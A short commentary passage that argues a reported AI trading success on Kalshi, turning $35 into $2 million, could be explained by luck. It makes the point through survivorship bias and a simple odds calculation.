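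Trading successes are the easiest to misread, because people who lose money seldom talk about it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* repeats a founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and the blogger believes him. With fair bets, the chance of doing this by luck is at most 35 ÷ 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000. If 100,000 people tried, one or two might succeed without any skill. The founder may well have an edge, but we could judge how surprising his result is only if Kalshi published the returns of everyone who let an AI trade, including those who lost money.
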